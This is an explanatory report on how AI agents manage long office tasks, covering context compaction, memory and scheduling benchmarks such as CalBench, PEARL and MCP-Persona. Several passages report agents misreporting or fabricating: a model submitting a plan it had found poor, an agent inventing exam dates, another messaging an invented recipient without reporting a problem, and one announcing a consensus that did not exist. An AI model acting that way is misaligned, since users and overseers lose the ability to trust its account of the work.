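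In November 2025, Anthropic developed a more elaborate version for long programming jobs (summarised in AI Engineer, 2026). An "initializer" agent turns the request into a list of features, a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. Each feature has a flag showing whether it passes its tests. Further agents then build one feature at a time. A test is better evidence that an item is finished than the agent's own opinion, but office work seldom has one. For example, an agent can check that an invitation is in the calendar, but not whether the guest intends to come.

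To-do lists also have a drawback. In one of METR's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and discovered at the fourth step that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway instead of going back. METR tentatively suggests that the model was strongly inclined to tick items off and averse to unticking them.

External memory can hold notes as well as a list of steps. The scaffold gives the agent tools to write, change and delete these notes, which remain after a run ends. For example, Anthropic reports that a Claude model playing a Pokémon game kept maps and running tallies over thousands of steps and continued from its own notes whenever its context was emptied.

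Compaction summarizes the record when it reaches a set length. In Anthropic's version, the default instruction is to write down anything helpful, including the current state, next steps and lessons learned. Developers can write their own instruction, but it replaces the default completely.

Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, measured how much a summary keeps. She had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read eight invented review articles on ageing research, about 329,000 tokens in all. The scaffold was set to compact the record at 180,000 tokens, but the last four articles arrived together and took it well past that mark. Compaction then reduced everything to a summary of 2,783 tokens. She searched the summary for three central facts and three details from the articles' tables, and found all of the central facts but none of the details. She tested only six facts in one run, and she searched for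 short strings such as "18", which can turn up by chance. Still, one would expect this result from a summary less than a hundredth as long as the original.

A gentler method is to clear old tool results. The scaffold deletes the text a tool returned but keeps the call itself in the record, so the model can see that it read a file and can read it again. In a small demonstration by He, clearing two of three documents cut the record from about 129,000 tokens to 43,000. Clearing needs no extra call to the model, and nothing is permanently lost as long as the original is still available. It therefore suits emails, which stay in the inbox, but not live search results, which may change.

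Clearing relies on fetching material on demand. The record holds only a short reference, such as a message ID or a file name, which the agent uses to load the text. The hard part for the agent is recognising when it needs to do so.

### A workshop in six weeks

Suppose an agent organises a workshop for 60 people that takes place on the Friday of week 6. It handles 400 emails of 800 tokens each, or 320,000 tokens, spread evenly over 30 working days. Its instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions take up another 10,000 tokens. The context window holds 200,000. (The agent's own replies and tool calls would fill it sooner, but leaving them out keeps the sums simple.)

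Without any measures, the window has room for 237 emails and is full on the Wednesday of week 4. Depending on the scaffold, the next request then fails or the oldest text drops out. So this scaffold compacts the record when it would pass 180,000 tokens. That happens on the Monday of week 4, when the 213th email arrives:

10,000 + 212 × 800 = 179,600 tokens

The model summarizes the 212 emails in 3,000 tokens, about the length of the summary in He's test. This leaves 14 tokens, or roughly ten words, per email. The new record has 13,000 tokens. The remaining 188 emails bring it to 163,400 by the end of week 6, so the scaffold does not need to compact it again.

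| What happens to it | Example | Where it is after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept word for word | The user's request, with the date and a budget of €6,000 | At the start of the record |
| Summarised | 40 emails with the venue, 32,000 tokens | One line: "Room booked 9:00–17:00, deposit paid" |
| Lost from the record | Ines Moreau, a speaker, must leave by 14:30 | Only in email 34, in the inbox |

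Moreau mentioned her train when she accepted the invitation on the Wednesday of week 1, so the agent gave her the 10:00 slot. By week 4 the train looked like a detail that the agent had already dealt with, so the summary records the decision, "Moreau: confirmed, 10:00", but not the reason for it.

On the Thursday of week 5, another speaker asks to move from 15:00 to the morning. The agent finds nothing in its record against swapping that talk with Moreau's, so it changes both events and sends the new programme to all 60 participants. On the Tuesday of week 6, Moreau writes that she had said at the start she would be on a train at 15:00. The agent has to undo the swap and write to everyone again, three days before the workshop.

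When the request for the swap came in, the record still had room for all seven of Moreau's emails. It held about 93,000 tokens, and the emails would have added 5,600. But nothing in the record suggested that there was anything to look for, and a summary that leaves something out normally reads as smoothly as a complete one.

The scaffold's developer could prevent this by changing the compaction instruction to require every condition that somebody attached to an acceptance. The developer could also add a standing rule that the agent must search the inbox for a person's name before moving their slot. Or the agent could write "must leave by 14:30" in the description of Moreau's calendar event. That may be the most reliable place, because the agent has to look up the event before it can change it.

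Notes would help too, and they take little space. If one email in five contained a lasting condition, 80 notes of 25 tokens each would come to 2,000 tokens. Choosing them is difficult because, as Anthropic observes, a model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. In week 1, for example, Moreau's train looks no more important than another speaker's question about parking.

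### Which techniques help which models

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and some other models can take in a million tokens, which would make compaction unnecessary here. But models use long records less reliably than short ones, an effect known as context rot. In February 2026, *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He) measured this effect and tested several remedies.

In one study, researchers built local copies of services such as Google Calendar, email and spreadsheets for 15 office-like tasks. In one task, the agent collects the dates of final exams from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers then added more courses, exams and messages without changing the request. They measured the size of each version by the number of tokens in all the tool output an agent would need to read, which ranged from 8,000 to 256,000. A program compared the final state of the files and services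 with the correct one. With a plain ReAct scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96% of the smallest versions and 15% of the largest.

The researchers tested three other models at 128,000 tokens, adding one technique at a time to the scaffold. With "context awareness", the scaffold shows the model after each tool call how much room is left in its context. With "programmatic tool calling", the model writes a program that makes the calls, much like the approach Pysklo and colleagues favour.

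| Technique | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Clearing tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Clearing earlier reasoning | 12.0% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
| Compaction | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Context awareness | 4.0% | 33.3% | 41.3% |
| Memory files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Each figure comes from 75 tasks, so the small differences mean little. Compaction appears to hurt GPT-5.2, but the gap is only two tasks. Compaction and clearing can also be expected to have small effects in this test, because for Gemini and GPT-5.2 they started only at 200,000 tokens, and without them the two models' runs averaged 101,000 and 141,000 tokens respectively. In many runs the scaffold presumably never used them.

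Programmatic tool calling is the only technique that clearly helped all three models. A program can go through every page of a product list and return the three items that matter, while an agent making single calls has to read all the pages itself and may stop after the first. Memory files and context awareness helped the two stronger models, Gemini and GPT-5.2, but seem to have hurt DeepSeek. Keeping notes takes skill, and a model without that skill puts its effort into the notes instead of the task. The models in the test date from late 2025, so the exact scores are out of date, but a technique is worth testing again whenever the model changes because its effect depends on the model.

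How a technique is implemented also affects results. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34% of the tasks without help, 40% with the researchers' version of programmatic tool calling, and 49% with Anthropic's own version. Zeng and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's version is closer to what the model was trained on. With the complete Claude Agent scaffold, which includes compaction and subagents, the same model completed only 27%. In some runs it started many subagents to collect quiz dates without giving them the tools they needed. The subagents found nothing, and the main agent, whose record was now full of useless text, invented some of the dates.

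### A scaffold for long everyday tasks

*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) combines most of these techniques in one scaffold. It splits a request into at most six subtasks and works through each with a ReAct loop. Each subtask passes only its answer and the names of the files it produced to the next, so later subtasks do not carry the whole history. If the record still reaches 90% of its limit, the scaffold summarises the older rounds but keeps the user's original request and the most recent actions unchanged. A separate check then compares the finished product with the original request, and a repair stage fixes whatever is missing.

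That last comparison at least partly addresses the problem in the workshop example. It would catch a programme that ignores the user's budget, because the request is still there word for word, but would probably miss Moreau's train, which was never in the request.

The name promises more than the runs deliver. "One day" refers to the tasks of daily life in the AgentIF-OneDay test, for which the agent produces things like reports and slides. With GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, a run took 54 minutes on average, and the limit was two hours. The researchers ran the 104 tasks with and without two of the scaffold's parts, and a language model graded the results on a scale from 0 to 1:

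| Version | Score | Average time | Tasks with a score of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.771 | 28 min | 9 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38 min | 3 |
| Final check and repair only | 0.804 | 30 min | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 54 min | 5 |

The final check added 3.3 points and only two minutes, but some of that gain is probably chance. The repair stage apparently ran in only about four tasks in that version, and those four would have had to go from almost nothing to almost full marks to produce the whole gain. The test also didn't measure the effect of memory, because Zheng and colleagues left it on in every version. Without it, the agent overran its context window or lost its place and could not finish. That supports using memory on long tasks, but it doesn't show how good this particular memory is.

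### From hours to weeks

An agent does a six-week job in several separate runs. It spends most of the time waiting for people to answer, and a timer or a new email starts it again, as with the scheduled runs described earlier. Servers restart and programs crash between runs, so the record of the job has to be stored somewhere that doesn't depend on any particular server or program.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company's hosted service keeps long-running agents going. The service separates the loop that calls the model from the computer where the agent runs code, and keeps both separate from the "session", a log in which the scaffold records every event and deletes nothing. If the loop crashes, a new one loads the log and continues from the last event. An action taken just before the crash may be missing from the log, so the new loop should check whether it happened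 before repeating it, as it would after a timeout.

The log also makes compaction less risky. Any summary is a guess about what later steps will need, and if the guess is wrong, the missing details can't be recovered without a copy of the original. In Anthropic's service, the agent can reread any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular decision. In the workshop example, it could reread the entries from the day it gave Moreau the 10:00 slot, though it would still need a reason to look.

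Notes that pile up over weeks need maintenance too, because some become outdated and others contradict each other. In May, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns, and tidies up the memory.

Other parts of these scaffolds have become unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early when it judged that its context window was nearly full. Compaction alone did not stop this, so Anthropic had the scaffold periodically start a fresh agent with a handover file. Claude Opus 4.5 did not wrap up early, so Anthropic removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the company also stopped dividing the building work into stages, but it kept the planner because without one the agent started too soon and built less. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude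 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by July the company had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its more advanced models.

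## How well do models schedule meetings and manage a person's time?

Language models have become good at finding a free slot in calendars they can see. They are worse at choosing between conflicting meetings, which depends on what the person cares about, and at agreeing on a time with people whose calendars are private. Researchers usually test these abilities separately, without the other applications an office agent would use. They also invent the people and their calendars, because real calendars are confidential and seldom record the right decision.

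### Finding a slot that fits

*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 1,000 calendar puzzles. Each puzzle included everyone's appointments as text, so the model needed no tools. In one puzzle, the model had to find the earliest half hour between 9:00 and 17:00 on a Monday when Gerald and Melissa were both free.

| Person | Busy on Monday |
|---|---|
| Gerald | 10:30–11:00, 12:00–14:00, 14:30–15:00 |
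| Melissa | 9:00–9:30, 10:00–11:00, 12:30–16:00 |

Both are free from 9:30 to 10:00, from 11:00 to 12:00 and from 16:00 to 17:00, so the answer is 9:30. Harder puzzles involved up to seven people on one day, or two people over up to five days. An ordinary program could have solved them all almost instantly, but the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved only 48.9%, even with five solved examples in its input. GPT-4o solved 43.7%, GPT-4 41.2%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 34.3% and GPT-3.5 19.9%.

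Reasoning models, trained to write out long working before they answer, did much better on this kind of problem. They can try a slot, find a clash and go back. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, compared five reasoning models with four conventional ones on BA-Calendar, a set of 2,000 problems with extra constraints such as time zones, gaps between meetings and priorities. The reasoning models o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 met every constraint in at least 80% of the problems, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B did so in fewer than half. But o3-mini, also a reasoning model, often did no better than GPT-4o.

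Most of the models could meet at least 70% of the constraints in a problem, but the conventional models had trouble meeting all of them at once. Meeting only some of the constraints isn't enough, because a time that suits four people is still wrong if it ignores the fifth person's time zone.

BA-Calendar measures difficulty by how few slots work:

constrainedness = 1 − (slots that meet every constraint ÷ all slots)

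Gerald and Melissa's puzzle has 16 possible starting times on the hour or half-hour, and five of them work, so its constrainedness is 1 − 5/16, or about 0.69. Every model became less accurate as constrainedness rose, although the reasoning models wrote out more reasoning for the harder problems. All nine models were released by February 2025, so they are nearly two years behind the models of December 2026.

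The *NATURAL PLAN* calendar puzzles are now too easy to tell good models apart. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on four kinds of puzzle. The calendar puzzles were the easiest, with scores close to the maximum. In November, *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) reused all 1,000 of them, but to study which time a model gives by default when several would work.

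Larger scheduling problems are still hard for models without tools. *SCHEDBench* (Sharma and Sharma, August 2026) tested 13 models on 1,132 problems from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics. The problems involved assigning jobs to machines, ordering the activities in a project, drawing up university timetables or giving nurses their shifts, but not scheduling meetings. The machine problems had almost 700 constraints on average. GPT-5.5 produced a valid schedule for 55.9% of all the problems, Gemini 3 Flash for 29.5%, and the other 11 models for 25% or less each. GPT-5.5 solved 98% of the machine problems but only one of the 21 timetables.

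A valid schedule can still be a poor one. On a subset of 470 plainly worded problems, half of GPT-5.5's valid schedules were within 4.3% of the best known solution, but a few were so bad that the average gap was 747%.

Sharma and Sharma also changed the names, the wording and the order of the constraints in the same 470 problems. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 84.0% to 61.5%, although the problems were mathematically identical. When they made one change at a time, reordering had the clearest effect, but the effect was larger than chance would explain for only five models, and GPT-5.5 was not among them. With this kind of sensitivity, a user could get a worse schedule because they mentioned the school run last instead of first.

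GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is older than GPT-6 Astra. The test also forbade tools and required the models to output only the schedule, whereas an agent can run code.

### Leaving the search to a solver

Instead of looking for the slot itself, a model can write down the constraints and hand them to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of conditions. For Gerald and Melissa, the model would write something like this:

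```
find the earliest start, in half-hour steps, where
    9:00 <= start <= 16:30
    Gerald:   start is not 10:30, 12:00, 12:30, 13:00, 13:30 or 14:30
    Melissa:  start is not 9:00, 10:00, 10:30, or any time from 12:30 to 15:30
```

The solver returns 9:30. If no time worked, it could show that too. The approach looks most promising for large problems, because the number of possible schedules grows very quickly as people and days are added, while the number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of appointments.

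Amonkar and colleagues tested whether it works in practice, using the calendar puzzles and others about trips between cities, visits to friends around San Francisco, and logic. Each model either answered directly, wrote a Python program to find the answer, or wrote the constraints for a solver called Z3. If a program crashed or found no solution, the model could revise it up to five times.

Models did worse when writing code or constraints than when answering directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and puzzle type. Their Python programs also solved less than half as many of the hardest puzzles as of the easiest in 10 of 12 combinations, excluding the calendar puzzles, which were too easy for this comparison.

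Amonkar and colleagues checked a sample of failures by hand and found that most came from constraints the model had stated wrongly, for example by treating a start time as an end time or writing 9:16 instead of 9:18. With one model, Qwen3, these made up 95% of the errors in meaning. The solver's search was rarely at fault, but a solver can't catch a wrongly stated constraint, because it finds a valid answer to the wrong problem. In other cases the model worked out an answer in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed it, which defeats the purpose of having a solver.

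In a similar but smaller experiment, Sharma and Sharma had nine of their models write solver code for the 470 problems in their varied wording. GPT-5.4's score rose from 8.5% to 39.6%, and it solved all 100 machine problems this way after solving none directly. GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also improved, but the other six models got worse, with Qwen3.5-27B falling from 34.7% to 14.6%. The experiment did not include GPT-5.5.

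A solver therefore seems most useful when the search is hard and the constraints are easy to write down correctly. The machine problems are like this, with hundreds of lines in much the same form. With meetings, a reasoning model can often search the two or three calendars by itself, and is more likely to make a mistake in reading the constraints. An agent can avoid part of that risk by using the calendar's tool for suggesting times, which takes the busy periods straight from the calendar. The model then only has to interpret what people wrote in their messages, such as Deepa Rao's need to finish by 13:00 in the interview example.

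### Learning what a person prefers

When the calendar is full and several people want the same hour, an assistant has to choose between meetings rather than find a free slot. A good human assistant knows which meeting the boss would keep, mostly from having watched earlier decisions. In January, *PEARL* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of this ability called CalConflictBench.

The test has ten invented users from two organisations, in roles modelled on research laboratories and technology companies. Each user has hidden rules for choosing between events, which might give priority to deadlines or to the people the user manages. Over a simulated year, the agent makes 104 decisions for each user. Each time, it must accept exactly one of five clashing events, and it then receives feedback. An agent that guessed at random would be wrong 80% of the time.

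GPT-5 was wrong 35% of the time, as was Qwen3-30B-Think, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong 38% of the time. Many of GPT-5's errors were near misses. The agents also ranked the five events, and Li and colleagues scored each ranking by the position of the right event:

ranking score = 1 − (places below the top ÷ 4)

GPT-5 averaged 0.83, so the right event was on average about 0.7 places below the top.

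GPT-5 learned little from the feedback. It was wrong in 39% of the first 25 decisions and in 35% of all 104. Between the first and last quarters of the year, its error rate fell by 9% in relative terms, and some other models got slightly worse.

The test's design explains part of this. The models saw at most 20 past decisions, or about ten weeks' worth at two decisions a week. A model deciding in December had roughly as much history as it had in mid-March, so one wouldn't expect much improvement in between. But the limit can't be the only reason, because when Li and colleagues varied the history shown to Qwen3-8B from one decision to 20, more history brought no consistent gain.

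Their training method, PEARL, gives the agent an external memory with a fixed number of short rules about the user, such as which attendees or topics matter most. Before each decision, the agent can read these notes and rewrite them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, to use them well. Training rewarded correct decisions equally throughout the year, but changed the weight of two other rewards. With *t* as the number of the current decision and *N* as the total:

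weight for using the notes = 0.5 × (1 − *t*/*N*)

weight for a good ranking = 0.5 × *t*/*N*

The agent therefore gets more reward for keeping notes early in the year, when it knows little about the user, and more for putting the right event near the top later on.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wrong decisions | Fall in error, first to last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | −3% |
| With notes, no training | 41% | 5% |
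| Trained on examples of correct decisions | 27% | 33% |
| PEARL | 12% | 76% |

After PEARL training, a small model made about a third as many mistakes as GPT-5. The notes alone helped very little.

It is less certain that PEARL teaches a model to learn a new user's preferences. The same generator produced the training and test calendars, so the model may partly have learned what this generator's professors and chief executives tend to prefer. More than half of the improvement came from ordinary training on examples, which fits that explanation. The invented users also follow their rules consistently. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real people also decide based on tiredness, stress or not being in the mood for meetings, none of which appears in a calendar.

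GPT-5 had been out for about 16 months by December 2026. Its successors may well learn more from feedback, but the calendar puzzles above don't test this, because they contain no preferences to learn.

### Agreeing on a time when calendars are private

Arranging a meeting often involves people whose calendars the agent can't read. If each of them has an agent too, the agents must agree on a time by exchanging messages, and every message reveals some private information. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with groups of five agents. Each agent has a private calendar of 16 slots, many already filled with errands. Five meetings arrive one after another, and each involves three of the agents.

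Every meeting goes through four phases:

1. The agents talk, in private messages or a group chat.
2. Agents outside the meeting may move an earlier commitment that stands in its way, if somebody has contacted them.
3. Each participant separately submits the changes to its own calendar.
4. A program checks that all three participants entered the meeting in the same slot, and that earlier meetings are still in the same slot for everyone involved.

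An agreement in the chat is therefore not enough. If two agents enter slot 7 and the third enters slot 8, the meeting fails.

The difficulty score is the share of all possible arrangements that work. With *T* slots, *M* meetings and *F* arrangements that fit every calendar:

*d* = *F* ÷ (*T*! / (*T* − *M*)!)

Five meetings can be arranged in 16 slots in 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12, or 524,160, ways. If about 5,200 of those arrangements fit, *d* is 0.01, and a lower *d* means a harder task.

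Zou and colleagues measured both whether the meetings took place and how much rescheduling they required. Moving an errand has a cost of 1 in half of the tasks and 1, 2 or 3 in the others. A solver with access to all five calendars computes the schedule with the lowest cost, and an agent's excess cost is the amount by which its own cost exceeds its share of that minimum.

The privacy measure, called Valuations of Possible States (VPS), compares what an observer believes about another agent's calendar with knowing nothing. At the start, the observer gives every slot a 0.5 probability of being busy. After the messages:

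leakage = sum over all slots of | probability that the slot is busy − 0.5 |

A slot adds 0 if the observer learned nothing about it and 0.5 if the observer is now certain about it. After every meeting, the researchers asked each agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed, and counted only changes towards the truth. A separate model that read the messages found more leakage, so the figures are best read as minimums.

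| Model | Meetings scheduled, equal costs | Meetings scheduled, varied costs | Excess cost, varied costs | Leakage, varied costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 93% | 79% | 0.53 | 8.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90% | 84% | 0.38 | 15.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 79% | 0.59 | 7.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86% | 82% | 0.36 | 8.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85% | 84% | 0.43 | 12.85 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 83% | 77% | 1.49 | 4.60 |
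| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 77% | 0.24 | 3.49 |

Different models played in the same groups, so a model's success also depended on its partners, and small differences between the rows mean little. However, GPT-5.4 Mini's excess cost stands out. The model revealed little and withheld information its partners needed. It mentioned its own costs or constraints in 6.3% of its messages, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its partners had less chance to schedule around its high-cost commitments.

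Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less and had the lowest excess cost, but it missed nearly a quarter of its meetings, and a missed meeting adds nothing to this measure. Its result is therefore only limited evidence that models can protect privacy without raising costs. Sending more messages did not reliably lower costs for any model.

VPS covers only people's busy times and how inconvenient it would be for them to move things. The calendars also included the reasons people were busy, such as an appointment at an eating disorder clinic, and the agents revealed none of these. In an example from *Capable but Careless* (2026), a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague the day's busy times from a calendar that included an oncology appointment and an interview with a competitor. The model sent only the times, though this was a single run.

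For comparison, Zou and colleagues gave the same tasks to simple programs that exchange numbers instead of sentences. Under a protocol called IMAP (unrelated to the email standard), the participants send the organiser the cost of every slot, and the organiser picks the one with the lowest cost. IMAP scheduled every meeting with two messages each, at an excess cost of 0.26 when costs were equal and 0.32 when they varied. Another protocol, DSM, has adjustable privacy. Its most private setting leaked nothing measurable but scheduled fewer than half of the meetings, while the setting that favoured low costs scheduled nearly all of them.

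These protocols show what is possible with nearly full disclosure and with almost none. Their leakage scores cannot be compared with the language models' scores, because a program's messages have fixed meanings and the researchers could calculate the leakage directly. The success rates can be compared, and IMAP's 100% shows that every task was solvable, so the models' failures came from poor coordination. If all assistants shared such a protocol, they would have little need to converse in ordinary language. Language is useful when some participants are people or when their assistants have no protocol in common.

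CalBench tested models that were current in spring 2026, though GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash were small even then. *MASBench* (October 2026) uses more realistic calendars, which cover five days in ten-minute steps and include sleep and meals.

The agents in CalBench also cooperate and report their calendars truthfully. In real life, the other side may want a time that suits only them. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent looks after its user's interests in such a negotiation. According to Microsoft's project page, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly all of its meeting and purchasing tasks, but often got the user a worse result than they could have. For example, an agent that accepts the first time offered schedules the meeting, even if it's at eight in the morning and the user hates early starts.

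*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) attributes agents' weakness in negotiation to habits that are useful in a general assistant, such as openness, agreeableness and eagerness to reach a consensus. These habits make an agent predictable and easy to exploit. The study uses reinforcement learning to train small models out of them, with calendar negotiation as one of six training tasks.

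### One agent for several people

A team might instead share one agent that collects everybody's availability and proposes a time. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement in April in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* and later added newer models, bringing the total to 26. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users. In some conversations the users gave all their constraints at the start, and in others they revealed some only when the agent asked. The agent succeeded if it settled on a time that met the stated constraints of everyone who had to attend.

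GLM-5.3 did best, with 80.1%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 73.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 69.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 68.5% and the two Llama 3 models about 23%. The agents found scheduling harder than the study's other tasks, which involved conflicting instructions and access to confidential data. Of all the models in these scheduling tests, the leading ones in this study are the closest to those of December 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol is only one generation behind GPT-6 Astra.

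Some failures came from models not asking for information they needed. GLM-5.3's success rate fell from 85.2% when users volunteered everything to 75.0% when they held something back. Llama-3-70B often committed to a time before asking for missing availability, and in one conversation it announced a consensus even though a participant had plainly said the time didn't work.

The models had more trouble keeping track of who had said what than finding a suitable slot. When Yang and colleagues reran the test on four models with the same constraints, but with a single organiser answering for everybody, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when it received all the constraints at the start.

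The success rates depend on the simulated users. When the weaker GPT-4o Mini played the users, it followed its instructions less reliably, and the success rates of the three models tested this way fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Real colleagues could be even harder to schedule with, because they answer late, change their minds or reply to the wrong email.

A scaffold could take over some of the tracking. It might keep a table of who has to attend and what each person answered, and block the agent from creating the event until every required answer is in. The model could still misread an answer, but the agent couldn't book a meeting with someone it had never asked.

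## How well do agents handle office work that spans several applications?

The best agents of late 2026 can carry out most of the individual steps in office work, such as finding a message, changing an event or filling in a spreadsheet. They are less dependable when they have to find out for themselves what the job requires, or when a step needs a colleague's permission. In a November test of simulated workdays, the best agent got everything right in 68% of its attempts, but it succeeded on all three attempts for only half of the tasks.

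### How the tests work

Researchers test agents on this kind of work in simulated workspaces, like the one in Weekday's interview task. In a real office, the mail is confidential, the calendar can't be restored for a second attempt, and every mistaken email reaches a real person. Researchers reset the simulated workspace before each run. When the agent stops, a program compares the mailbox, calendar and files with the result the researchers wanted.

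Most tests check only the final state, because an agent can often reach it in several good ways. If the user wants Ana at a meeting, it doesn't matter whether the agent found her address in the contacts or in an old email.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, built working copies of 12 personal applications, including Slack, Instagram and Lark, an office suite from the Chinese company ByteDance. In one of their tasks, the user wants a review meeting next Monday from 10:00 to 12:00 in the main conference room, with a colleague called Zhao as host. The workspace contains Zhao's phone number, but Lark's tool for creating events identifies people by an internal user ID, which the user doesn't mention. A successful run goes like this:

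1. The agent calls `user_batchGetId` with Zhao's phone number and receives her ID.
2. It works out the date of next Monday and calls `calendarEvent_create` with the ID, the time and the room.
3. The copy of Lark adds the event to the stored calendar.
4. A language model compares the agent's arguments with a reference version, and a separate check looks at what has actually changed in the calendar.

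Weaker models often skipped the first step. They put the phone number where the ID belonged, or made up an ID, and then the call failed or the agent stopped without reporting a problem.

The copies have to reject bad calls as the real applications do, or an agent could pass the test with calls that would fail in practice. The researchers therefore sent both correct and deliberately faulty calls to the real applications, recorded the replies, and had a language model write a program that reproduced them. They tested the copy of Lark on 50 recorded calls, half of which had failed. It accepted or rejected the call as the real Lark had in 47 cases. A copy written from the documentation alone did so in only 29, so the documentation evidently omits much of how the tools behave.

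Tests also differ in how they score partly finished work. If an agent passes four out of five checks on every task, a test that averages the checks gives it 80%, and a test that requires all of them gives it zero. In MCP-Persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 38.7% on the intermediate steps but scored above 80% on only about one task in ten.

### Finding what the user left out

The full MCP-Persona test has 173 tasks. Wang and colleagues removed from the requests whatever an agent could look up in the applications, such as a colleague's ID. In one task, the user wanted to send a supervisor, Song Ke, a polite message asking for leave, and didn't name an application. Song Ke's ID was in Lark. The agent sent the message through another chat application, WeCom, to a recipient it had invented, and then stopped. The message was on topic, so a user who read only the text would have had no reason to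 suspect a mistake.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best in the main comparison, each correctly completing 41.5% of the changes and lookups that the tasks required. In a smaller experiment, the researchers hid the tools for applications that a task didn't need. This raised GPT-5's score from 29% to 46% and Qwen3.5-Plus's from 44% to 48%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse. Fuller written instructions for an application also had mixed effects. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 70% to 79% on a set of Lark tasks, but lowered it from 19% to 16% on tasks for the social network Rednote.

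The grading was fairly sound. Human reviewers checked 970 of GPT-5's checkpoints and agreed with the language model that graded them on 888. Some disagreements arose because the grader marked an agent down for reaching the right result with a different tool, so the true scores may be a little higher. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and the newest from early 2026.

Models of about the same age did far better in a test from Apple. Xiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,413 scenarios for *ASTRA-bench* about the lives of a few invented people. They first generated events, such as an evening at the theatre, and then the traces each event would leave, such as a calendar invitation, a confirmation email and some text messages. The workspace contains 622 of these items, about half of them text messages. Every scenario has a fixed current date, so "last Tuesday" refers to a specific day.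 In a harder scenario, the agent might have to find the restaurant the user visited with the person they met for coffee last Tuesday.

One of the two scoring methods uses milestones, which are steps the agent should complete, and minefields, which are things it must not do:

score = milestone score × (1 if the agent hit no minefield, otherwise 0)

An agent that finds the right restaurant but deletes a calendar event along the way therefore gets no credit. In the other method, GPT-5.1 graded how much of each task the agent had completed. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.91 out of 1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.905, while the weakest model, a small version of Qwen3, averaged 0.66.

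The milestones also show which part of the work caused trouble:

| Model | Finding the information | Writing the answer | Filling in tool arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

Every model was weakest at filling in arguments. For example, an agent can find the right dinner in the calendar but move it to the wrong hour. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed this weakness most clearly. It found information about as well as GPT-4.1 but had much more trouble turning it into a correct entry.

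Xiu and colleagues conclude that even the best models are not yet good enough to be effective personal assistants, but the scores they report make that hard to accept for the two strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored between 0.87 and 0.88 even on the most complex scenarios. Its successors probably come close to solving the test.

The tasks explain part of the gap between 0.91 here and 41.5% in MCP-Persona. More than half of the Apple scenarios need only simple sequences of tool calls, and just 170 need complicated ones. The requests also usually contain enough information for the agent to complete the task. In 17 scenarios they didn't, and the agent should have asked the user for the missing detail. The models' completion scores fell by between 0.15 and 0.41 on these, mostly because the agents went ahead without asking. Another 37 scenarios contained false information,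 which lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.23 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.03. Both groups are small, but agents' failure to ask for missing details also shows up in newer tests.

### Longer jobs and fuller workspaces

*The Tool Decathlon*, usually called Toolathlon, has longer tasks, which typically take an agent about 20 rounds. Its 108 tasks cover 32 applications with 604 tools. The applications range from Google Calendar and Notion to Kubernetes, which runs programs on groups of servers. The workspaces start full of realistic data, such as several online courses with dozens of students each, and a separate script for each task checks whether the agent has succeeded.

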